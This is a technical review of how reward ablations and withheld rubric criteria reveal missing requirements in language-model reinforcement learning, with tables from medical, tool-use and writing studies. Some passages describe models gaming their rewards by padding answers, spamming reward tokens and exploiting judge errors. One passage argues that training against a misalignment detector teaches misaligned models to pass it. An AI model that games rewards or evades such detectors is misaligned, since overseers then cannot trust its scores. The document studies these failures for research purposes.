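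A designer could protect the medical test prompts in this way, but not the withheld requirements, because the guarantee needs a large sample of independent draws and there are only ten requirements. Under the standard bound that Dwork and colleagues use, estimating even one average to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 independent draws.

A simpler protection is to reveal less. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a holdout that gives only yes-or-no answers. For the medical rubric, someone outside the training team could keep the withheld list and report only whether the score on any requirement had fallen by more than five points. The team would learn that something was wrong, but not which requirement to patch.

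Separate scores for each requirement reveal much more than one overall score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that with one overall score, the test set needed to track the best model so far grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users can weight many criteria as they like, it can grow with the square root, so a hundred times as many submissions may need ten times as much data. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions each. The attacker produced a false winner, an entry that ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data, in 49% of trials when it saw only new records in the overall score. The rate was 95% when it saw task-by-task scores for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task.

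Ordinary development inflates test scores much less than a deliberate attack does. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and chose settings such as the learning rate directly on the test data. This inflated the scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs, and it barely changed the ranking of models. A designer who revises a rubric five times and tests it on a thousand prompts therefore runs little risk of fitting it to chance features of those prompts. The greater risk is patching the rubric specifically to cover the withheld requirements.

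Using a withheld score to reject models is safer than using it to repair them. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10 of every 100 trained models are aligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard the models that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train models to pass the test, the post predicts that the chance will stay near 10%, because misaligned models will learn to pass too. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that successive attempts share people, data and ideas, so one failure makes the next more likely. It adds that an organization may be willing to discard only a few runs, and that training on something very similar to a reserved test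 can spoil that test.

Rotation uses up requirements quickly, since after five runs the designer has seen results for all ten. A designer who expects to revise the rubric should set one fold aside before the rotation starts and score it only once, at the end. That fold then needs replacing. The programming benchmark *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) plans a new private set of at least 40 problems every six months, but new prompts would not make a requirement usable again once it has shaped the rubric. Requirements discovered after the designer has fixed the list, for example through users' complaints, make especially good replacements because the designer did not know about them when training began.

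## Training with one reward removed

When each requirement has its own reward model, designers can withhold a requirement just by setting that model's weight to zero. Several teams have done this with language models, usually to check that every reward is worth keeping. Some also published scores from before training, so readers can calculate both the withheld-score change and the omission cost.

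### One sum from several rewards

In the usual setup, separate models score separate requirements, and the policy trains on a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × factuality + w₃ × completeness − drift penalty.

This version comes from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in sample answers, and the researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model split sentences at commas and semicolons and gave each piece +1, or −1 if it seemed irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The factuality model gave each whole sentence +1, or −1 if it seemed to contain a factual error. The completeness model gave the whole answer one score on an open-ended scale. The total reward added the relevance, factuality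 and completeness scores with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, then subtracted a drift penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the starting model.

Weights alone don't determine how much influence each reward has, since one reward may vary much more between answers than another. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes dominance by a single component as a common challenge for methods of this kind. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains models to write very long texts, rescales each reward to the same range before averaging them. Removing factuality from Wu and colleagues' sum also raises relevance from 27% to 50% of the total weight.

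### A leave-one-out table from 2023

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers. They then trained it with all three rewards and with each reward removed in turn. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
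| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Relevance removed | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Factuality removed | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Completeness removed | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Relevance and factuality each ended below the starting model's score when training left out its own reward. Completeness rose from 0.065 to 0.123 without its reward, but reached 0.266 with it.

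Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, so its answers grew to 179 tokens and completeness rose to 0.742, as expected if relevance and completeness compete for answer length. Without the factuality reward, the model tended to answer directly and ignore the passages, which made its answers short and relevant but often false. Completeness fell to −0.177, far below its starting value, which shows that a requirement can decline even while training rewards it.

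The omission cost also depends on the weight the requirement would have had. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues kept all three rewards but varied the weight on relevance. Relevance scores on test questions were 0.425 with a weight of 0.2, 0.513 with 0.3 and 0.637 with 0.4. A designer who would have chosen 0.4 would estimate the omission cost of relevance at roughly 0.39 instead of 0.27.

These scores come from the same reward models used in training, which are imperfect. The relevance model agrees with annotators on 69.6% of sentence pieces, and the factuality model on 77.8% of sentences. The fully trained model may have learned to exploit the factuality model's mistakes, which would inflate the omission cost. The withheld-score change avoids this problem, because neither the starting model nor the model trained without factuality was trained on the factuality model's scores.

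### Why the losses don't share a scale

The relevance and factuality scores are shares of text without a detected error, while completeness has no fixed range, so averaging the three omission costs would make no sense. A tempting solution is to divide each omission cost by what full training gained:

scaled loss = (score with all rewards − score when withheld) / (score with all rewards − score before training).

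A result of 1 means the score on the withheld requirement ended where it started. A result above 1 means the score fell, and a result below 1 means it kept some of the gain without its own reward.

| Requirement | Withheld-score change | Omission cost | Gain from full training | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | −0.265 | 0.267 | 0.002 | about 130 |
| Factuality | −0.095 | 0.185 | 0.090 | 2.1 |
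| Completeness | +0.058 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.7 |

The ratio for relevance is meaningless because it divides by a tiny gain. With scores rounded to three decimals, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003, which puts the ratio anywhere from 89 to 267. On the test questions, relevance was 0.513 both before and after full training, so the ratio is undefined. An average of the three scaled losses would be about 45, nearly all of it from relevance.

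Leaving relevance out of the average would be worse, because relevance fell furthest below its starting score. The ratio doesn't work whenever full training preserves a quality without improving it, which is often the case for important requirements. For example, a medical model may already recommend safe doses, and the designer mainly wants training to preserve that.

### The HelpSteer ablation

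In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) removed attributes from a different kind of training, in which a model learns to write answers that match given labels. People rated 37,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (the amount of detail). The researchers used these ratings to train a model that labeled a set of conversations, then trained Llama 2 70B on the labeled conversations. At test time they asked Llama for the top rating on all five attributes. They then repeated the training with one of the five labels removed.

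| Attribute | Measure | All labels | Own label missing | Worst result, and the missing label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | MT Bench, 1 to 10 | 7.54 | 7.17 | 6.92, correctness |
| Correctness | TruthfulQA | 0.561 | 0.547 | 0.522, verbosity |
| Coherence | Perplexity, lower is better | 2.88 | 2.97 | 3.72, verbosity |
| Complexity | Reading grade level | 8.66 | 8.02 | 8.02, complexity |
| Verbosity | Characters | 1,193 | 1,022 | 1,022, verbosity |

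Every attribute scored worse on its own measure when its label was missing, but for three of the five, removing a different label worsened that score more. One likely reason is that the labels overlap. Ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.85, so the correctness label still contains much of the information in a deleted helpfulness label. The measures may also be poor matches for the attributes.

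Removing helpfulness raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575, and Wang and colleagues suggest that optimizing only for helpfulness may make models less correct. However, this gain is the same size as the loss from removing correctness, so dismissing only one of them as noise would probably be inconsistent.

All five attributes also stayed above the level of a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without labels. This is only weak evidence that omissions are harmless, because the model was imitating existing answers. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that raise the reward, so it is much more likely to find ones that do badly on whatever the reward omits.

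### Reward removals in 2025 and 2026

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give a newer table in *LiveThinking* that includes a row for the starting model. Their model answers shoppers' questions during livestreams on Taobao, and they rewarded it for correctness, helpfulness and short reasoning.

| Training | Correct, % | Helpful, % | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.3 | 77.0 | 353 |
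| All three rewards | 92.3 | 96.8 | 153 |
| Correctness removed | 79.3 | 96.8 | 152 |
| Helpfulness removed | 87.3 | 72.3 | 145 |
| Length removed | 91.5 | 95.0 | 349 |

The scaled losses are usable here because full training substantially improved all three measures. They are 1.2 for correctness, 1.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for length, so each measure ended close to where it started when its reward was left out. Correctness fell 2.0 points below its starting score and helpfulness fell 4.7, which could be partly chance with 400 test questions. But they ended 13.0 and 24.5 points below their scores after full training. Those gaps are too large to be chance, so leaving out either reward gave up a real improvement.

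The damage can be much greater. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) trained a model to skip steps in its mathematical reasoning. In one run, the reward covered only correct answers and the share of steps skipped. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 88.17% to 51.00% even though correctness was rewarded, and responses got longer because the model filled them with skip markers. Accuracy was 85.00% with one more reward term, and the same when a second was added. Leaving out only the second term therefore did not reduce accuracy, while leaving out both reduced it by 34 points. No run left out only the first term, so its absence may account for the whole loss.

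*ATLAS* (2026) trains a model for visual reasoning with a reward for using special "functional" tokens and a penalty for spamming them. Without the penalty, the model collected the reward by producing up to 18.7 of these tokens per response, and its accuracy was 47.0 instead of 51.3.

Removing a reward sometimes improves another measure. *TRACE* (2026) trains agents to trace effects to their causes, with one reward for partly correct attributions and another for complete ones. The rate of complete attribution was 0.637 before training, 0.757 after training with both rewards, and 0.596 after training without the reward for complete attributions. But on cases labeled "no signal", removing that reward raised the score from 0.49 to 0.64. The score before training was 0.76, so the removal prevented only part of the decline.

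A reward can also be a poor proxy for what the designer wants. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) found that Tibetan–Chinese translation was better without a reward for matching the exact words of a reference translation. Without the reward for staying in the target language, however, the model mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

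*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to use software tools, removing each of five rewards in turn. Without the reward for correct argument values, the score on one benchmark rose by 1.6 points and the score on another fell by about 4. Neither benchmark measures argument values directly, so these figures aren't withheld scores in the strict sense. They are also hard to separate from other variation. The largest drop from removing any one reward was 6.0 points, and generating the training data with a different model changed the score on the same benchmark by 6.4 points.

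Repeated runs can show that a reward contributes almost nothing. In *CriticHack* (2026), a simulated robot's reward was a learned visual score multiplied by a verifier's estimate of whether the task had succeeded. On a drawer task, two runs with the full reward succeeded 56 and 52 times out of 64, and two runs with only the verifier's estimate succeeded 55 and 53 times.

### When rewards compete

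Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for when training on a combined reward improves one requirement and worsens another. For a single small training step,

change in a requirement's score ≈ step size × covariance of its reward with the total reward.

The covariance is calculated across the answers the model currently writes to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. It is positive when answers with a high total reward also tend to do well on the requirement.

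If the total is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term for each reward. For a requirement C that is in the objective, one of these terms is C's weight times its own variance, which is never negative. Withholding C removes that term and leaves the others. For one small step, with the other weights unchanged, this gives

withheld-score change ≈ step size × sum of (weight × covariance with C) over the trained rewards,

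omission cost ≈ step size × C's weight × variance of C.

The withheld-score change depends on whether C competes with the trained requirements. The omission cost depends on how strongly the designer would have rewarded C and how much the model's answers vary in meeting it, so a requirement can have a large omission cost without competing with anything. If competition nearly cancels the effect of C's own reward, full training barely changes the score on C, and the scaled loss becomes very large. This may have happened to relevance in the 2023 table. By the same algebra, removing C helps any requirement whose reward covaries negatively with C's, as the reward for completeness apparently did with the reward for relevance.

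Competition also depends on the model. Lu and Jiang trained three small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, using ten ways of combining them. They counted interference when one score fell substantially from its peak while another improved. This happened in 18 of the 20 runs with the two Qwen2.5 models, but in only one of the ten runs with the third model, from the newer Qwen3 series. *GD$^2$PO* (2026) also finds that conflict varies between models and during training, and that in a tool-use task it was higher early in training with three rewards than with two. A designer should therefore repeat a withholding experiment after changing the model, even if the objective stays the same.

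Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone, which in effect withheld clarity and conciseness. The clarity score rose from 0.030 to 0.893. The accuracy and clarity rewards overlap, since both require the final answer to be in a marked box. The conciseness score fell from 1.000 to 0.597, even though the average response shrank from 989 tokens to 505. This score compares each response with the average length so far in training, and every response gets full marks before training begins.

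The covariance rule can't replace the training run because it describes only one training step. With equal weights on all three rewards, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, even though its covariance with the total reward was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts.

### From ablations to estimates of incompleteness

Researchers designed these experiments to show that each part of a reward helps, which affects the parts they tested. Abdelaziz and colleagues added a reward for choosing the right tool after pilot runs showed that the model struggled with it. They set the weight on argument values to 0.1 after much higher and lower weights did not produce similar gains. Researchers probably often leave out rewards that make no difference when they publish, so the average loss from removing a reward in published tables is likely to be larger than the loss from omitting a typical known requirement.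 Some of the rewards, such as the tool-name bonus, are also only training aids, which designers want only because they help the model make working tool calls.

Estimating incompleteness would require drawing requirements at random from a full list of what the designer wants. Detailed factuality is a natural candidate for that list, because *LongWriter-Zero* acknowledges that its writing reward doesn't fully cover it. Researchers could score factuality before and after training without removing any reward.

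Removing one reward at a time may also understate the problem, since a real objective probably lacks many requirements. *What Broke & Why* (2026) removed all of an agent's auxiliary rewards at once, and the agent collapsed into calling tools repeatedly. The experiments that remove them one by one are unfinished, so nobody yet knows whether one missing reward caused the collapse or several did.

Finally, the designer needs to know how closely each withheld requirement is related to the trained ones. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) offer a way to measure this. They train separate models on different rewards and record how each model's probabilities for a set of answers differ from the starting model's. They use these differences to predict the scores that a new reward gives to other answers. The new reward's coverage is the share of variance in its scores that these predictions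 explain. A withheld requirement with high coverage may still not improve, because its relationship to the trained rewards can be negative, as it would be between conciseness and a reward for length.

In one experiment, models trained on 20 different rewards varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. Twenty withheld requirements may therefore provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones would. A designer can check whether the withheld requirements range from low to high coverage, but can't calculate the coverage of an unknown requirement because there is no reward to score it with.

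## Grading rubric-trained models on withheld criteria

Removing one reward at a time takes a separate training run for each requirement. Researchers who work with rubrics can avoid this by training a model on one list of criteria and grading it on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for medical questions, and the score on one set of withheld criteria fell by more than half. The study also varied the reward, the judge and the length of the answers, and the results suggest that missing criteria account for only part of the fall.

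### One list for training, two for grading

The study trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. A typical rubric had 20 to 30 criteria. A small model, Doubao-mini, judged each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Each run took 300 steps of GRPO with eight answers per prompt, and the researchers used three random seeds.

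They tested the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. It has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Many apply to a single conversation and name things a good answer would contain. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply more widely and cover behavior on which physicians strongly agreed. *RubricsTree* (2026) gives emergency referrals, responses to uncertainty and the avoidance of unsafe advice as examples.

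The training rubrics included neither the conversation-specific criteria nor the consensus criteria. The study calls the score on the conversation-specific criteria "coverage" and treats it as the score that training optimizes, because those criteria resemble the training rubrics. It uses the consensus criteria as the withheld requirements.

| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
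| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training | 32.1 | 26.0 |

The withheld score fell by 28.1 points. All three seeds ended between 24.3 and 28.4, and the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers trained the smaller model again and saved checkpoints, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps. Its consensus score on a sample of prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in those steps and ended at 23.8.

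The trained model answered one test prompt, "My baby has a fever," with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria that applied. One requires a clear referral to emergency care that isn't buried in other text. The other requires the answer to ask for missing information or explain what to do in each likely situation.

### Why one judge graded both lists

DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both lists, while Doubao-mini had judged the answers during training. Because the same judge graded both lists, the difference between the rise in coverage and the fall in the consensus score must come from the content of the criteria. If Doubao-mini had graded coverage and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the consensus criteria, coverage might have risen only because the model had learned to write answers that Doubao-mini scores highly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have recorded a fall on both lists if it had graded both.

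Scores on the consensus criteria fell under all three judges, but the size of the fall still depends on the judge, and the largest was more than three times the smallest. When graded by Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose 17.7 points and the consensus score fell 8.2. With DeepSeek as the judge, coverage rose 5.5 points and the consensus score fell 28.1. With GPT-5.6-luna, the consensus score fell 19.3 points, from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after.

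A single judge may also be more accurate on one list than on the other. On a scale that counts passes and failures equally, DeepSeek's agreement with physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On the criteria about complex responses, it was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians. The physicians' verdicts are also noisy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed 60,896 of them and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases.

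A judge's mistakes during training can also worsen a model's performance on requirements that are in the rubric. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the training reward rose while three stronger judges scored its answers lower and lower on the rubric criteria. They point out that a single mistaken award of credit can make training encourage an answer it should discourage.

### The consensus criteria are not a random sample

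Exchangeability is hard to defend here because the consensus criteria are not a random sample from RubricHub's rubrics. Physicians wrote them for another purpose, and HealthBench kept the ones that physicians agreed on. Unknown requirements are probably less obvious than these criteria.

The result depends heavily on which criteria are withheld. Both lists were absent from training, so a designer could have used either as the withheld set. The withheld-score change would have been +5.5 with the conversation-specific criteria and −28.1 with the consensus criteria, so a designer who used only the conversation-specific list might have concluded that the omissions were harmless. The training rubrics omit many things of both kinds, and neither number estimates the average effect of training on all of them.

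The consensus criteria aren't fully withheld either. In the training rubric for the patient with pain after a car accident, criteria about recognizing an emergency carry 59 of the 233 points. Training therefore rewarded part of what the consensus criteria require, but the score still fell. This overlap is a reason to suspect that something other than omission contributed to the drop.

### Length, weights and drift

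The researchers changed one feature of the training at a time. Each trained model's score in the table is an average over three seeds, with DeepSeek as the judge.

| Training reward | Consensus criteria | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
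| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Answer length alone can't explain why some rewards did less damage than others. Training made the answers about four times as long. Halving the response limit made them 42% shorter but raised the consensus score by only 1.1 points. The models trained on grouped criteria wrote longer answers than these shortened ones and scored 7.8 points higher. However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if length had stayed the same.

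Revising the weights didn't help either, although the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed all weight from formatting and duplicates.

At a strength of 0.01, the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, removed most of the gain in coverage and barely helped the consensus score. At 0.04, the consensus score recovered to 49.3, but the model had changed little. The researchers had predicted that rewritten groups would still lead the weighted sum by at least 5 points at that strength, but the lead was 4.3. Combining the groups with the weaker 0.01 penalty worked better. The consensus score was 48.0 and coverage was 30.5, so the model kept about 70% of the weighted sum's gain in coverage and lost only 6.1 points on the consensus criteria.

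The training material itself didn't cause the problem, since fine-tuning the model to imitate RubricHub's published answers raised its consensus score to 66.3. RubricHub had chosen each answer as the best of six by rubric score, so mild selection on an incomplete rubric was compatible with a large improvement on the withheld criteria.

### Sums and groups

Grouping criteria changes which answers earn the most reward, even when they stay the same. Suppose the rubric for the baby's fever has four criteria in two groups.

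| Criterion | Group | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age | Urgency | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says when to seek emergency care | Urgency | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends fluids | Home care | 2 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | Home care | 2 | No | Yes |

Under additive aggregation, answer A earns 6 of 10 points and answer B earns 7. B makes up for not asking the baby's age with two easy pieces of advice. Conjunctive aggregation gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

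reward = sum of (group weight × product of the group's verdicts) / total weight.

Each verdict is 1 or 0. Answer A still earns 0.6, for the urgency group, while B earns 0.4, for home care.

Grouping the criteria also changes the incentive to improve, because meeting one criterion more often earns little if the model rarely meets the rest of the group and more if it usually does. Under the sum, asking the baby's age 10 percentage points more often always adds 0.03 to the average reward. With groups, if the two urgency criteria are independent, it adds 0.06 times the chance that the answer also says when to seek emergency care, which is 0.012 if that chance is 20% and 0.054 if it is 90%.

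The total is still the sum of the group scores, so B gets full credit for home care despite failing on urgency. Neither rule penalizes an answer that hides the emergency advice under pages of other text, because no criterion in this rubric covers this.

In the study, grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. With the larger model, it recovered 11.4 points. A change in the score on withheld criteria can therefore reflect how the criteria are grouped as well as which ones are omitted.

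The study's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. It recovered 10.8 points. Without the failure conditions, the score was 2.3 points lower, which is within the variation between seeds. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3, nearly the same as ProRubric, so requiring every criterion to hold probably isn't essential. In all these versions, no criterion earns a fixed reward by itself. DeepSeek both designed ProRubric's groups and graded the answers, but the score was similar in a run where another model designed the groups.

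The training judge read all the criteria in a group and returned one verdict, rather than a separate verdict on each criterion for software to multiply. A judge that assesses a whole group, or rates the whole answer from 1 to 10, may also be influenced by things that no criterion mentions. If it gives long answers lower scores, for example, the new aggregation method has also added a requirement that was missing from the rubric.

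The researchers tested the incentives directly by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points when the criteria were summed, but lowered it by 0.3 when the same criteria were grouped. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points with the sum and 0.8 with groups. Grouping therefore removed the reward for superficial mentions but did not increase the penalty for omitting essential advice. The judge may have overlooked many of the deletions, as the judges that Fan and Yoon tested did.

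### Adding a missing criterion under both rules

Every training rubric also included an added general criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This comes close to testing omission and aggregation together.

| Consensus score | Without the added criterion | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
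| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion raised the score by 8.2 points under the sum and 6.3 under ProRubric. Switching from the sum to ProRubric raised it by 10.8 points without the criterion and 8.9 with it. Together, the two changes recovered 17.1 points, about 61% of the loss. Their separate gains add up to 19.0 points, so they overlap only slightly. Neither change reduced coverage.

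The omission cost of this criterion, measured on the consensus score, is 8.2 points under the weighted sum, less than a third of the withheld-score change. This only approximates the omission cost of the consensus criteria, because the added criterion is similar to them but not the same. The training judge also applied the criterion badly, so a better judge might have recovered more points. DeepSeek checked a sample of the judge's failing verdicts on answers produced before training and rated 52% of them unwarranted.

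The comparison only partly tests aggregation, because ProRubric also rewrites the criteria and adds failure conditions. The two changes also don't explain the whole drop from the untrained model's score, since the best score in the table is still 11 points below it.

### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

The researchers repeated the comparison in other domains using four general criteria: whether an answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. They also asked two judges, without giving the judges a rubric, to choose between answers from the untrained model and answers from the model trained on a weighted sum.

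| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek prefers untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, training on the rubrics raised the score on the withheld criteria, but the study did not establish why. In dialogue, the score fell, though both judges preferred the trained model more often than not.

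The judges disagree almost completely about the science answers. The trained model's answers covered more of the relevant material, but the share that avoided repetition and unhelpful content fell by about 35 percentage points. DeepSeek seems to have given the extra material more weight than the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. The four withheld criteria can show that the answers became less focused, but whether they became worse depends on how much the user values completeness.

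Regrouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science rubrics are also much shorter than the others and include penalties, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

### Separating judge error from gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had reported a similar reversal a few months earlier and attributed it to what the rubrics left out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with one run using a weak judge and one using a strong judge in each domain. A panel of three leading models from different companies later graded the answers. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

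To find judge errors, they kept the answers and rubrics fixed and compared the training judge's verdicts with the panel's. They concentrated on criteria for which the training judge had just started to give credit, because these show what training is currently teaching the model. At each checkpoint, 25 steps after the last,

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

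Suppose the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 10, 6 and 4. If all three panel judges reject the criterion with a weight of 6, the rate is 6/20, or 30%. A criterion that only two of them reject doesn't count as an error, which keeps the estimate conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rise is more informative than the level, because answers vary between checkpoints and an error-prone judge will newly credit some criteria by mistake even if the model has learned nothing.

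In about a third of the errors, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several required parts even though the answer lacked one of them. This is a concern for conjunctive aggregation, which combines many criteria into one long requirement, because a judge that often overlooks a missing part when there are two will probably do no better when there are ten.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak of the panel's score without consulting the panel. They compared the probability the model assigns to good answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run. A designer could use the gap to choose a stopping point without looking at withheld scores, but it can't detect damage to anything outside the rubric.

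To look for gaps in the rubric, they compared the same panel's preferences with and without it. As described earlier, in the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Majority vote gave a clear winner both with and without the rubric on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

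The rubric-free judges still had instructions to rate five qualities from 1 to 7 and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. These five qualities work as a second set of withheld criteria.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
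| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |

The same panel made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' general ability can't explain the reversal. But without the rubric, the judges can both consider qualities it doesn't mention and weigh the listed ones differently, for example by treating a missing emergency warning as decisive. The reversal shows that the rubric score is a poor measure of overall quality, but not which of these changes is responsible.

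### Missing penalties or a bad sum

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics give too much weight to what an answer should include and too little to what it should avoid. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria, which require an answer to contain something, had 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which require it to be free of errors or unwanted content, had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

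The imbalance makes sense because an author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way to be misleading or tedious. Unknown requirements may therefore include an unusually large share of prohibitions. If so, a designer who withholds criteria at random from a rubric like these will mostly withhold facts to include and probably underestimate the harm to everything else.

The evidence that missing penalties cause the damage is weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once and call their evidence correlational. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without penalty criteria in their training rubrics. They suspect the model-written penalties were too generic to catch real mistakes. The overall HealthBench score may also be poor at detecting the damage, since in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* a similar score rose while the consensus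 score fell sharply. In that study, the withheld score fell even with science rubrics that included penalties, and rose with writing rubrics that had none.

Other work supports the view that a rubric's content matters. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), which grades sets of search results, removing the negative criteria lowered the grader's agreement with people from 79.3% to 72.8%, though this tested grading rather than training.

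Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, tested how repairing rubrics affects training. They prompted a model to write bad answers that fully satisfied a rubric, and then to repair the rubric until those answers no longer did. The reward remained an equally weighted sum, and the average number of criteria barely changed. On one benchmark that adjusts for length, a small model's win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on the original rubrics and 24.3% after training on the repaired ones. Better criteria can therefore help a great deal without changing how they are combined.

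The regrouping runs are the main evidence that additive aggregation is a cause. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies a related weakness in sums, which can give the same reward to answers that meet quite different criteria. However, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent benefit from other ways of combining the verdicts. That paper studied the grading of existing answers, and a sum may rank ordinary answers well but still fail after 300 training steps have pushed a model toward the easiest points.

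The two explanations are compatible. A summed score rises with every extra item, and without penalties, padding doesn't lower it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose reweighting the criteria, adding targeted penalties or updating the rubric during training. All of these change what goes into the reward but could still leave it a sum, as Rubric Dropout does when it randomly removes criteria.

To separate the explanations, researchers could start with expert-written rubrics that contain many penalties and randomly reserve half of the penalties for scoring. They would then train four models from the same starting point:

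| | No penalties in training | Other half of the penalties in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Groups | Model 3 | Model 4 |

The training judge should give a separate verdict on every criterion in all four runs, and software should add or multiply the verdicts. This would stop the judge from applying its own standards when it grades criteria as a group. The penalties should have the same total weight under both rules. A different judge should score the reserved half at several checkpoints and with several seeds.

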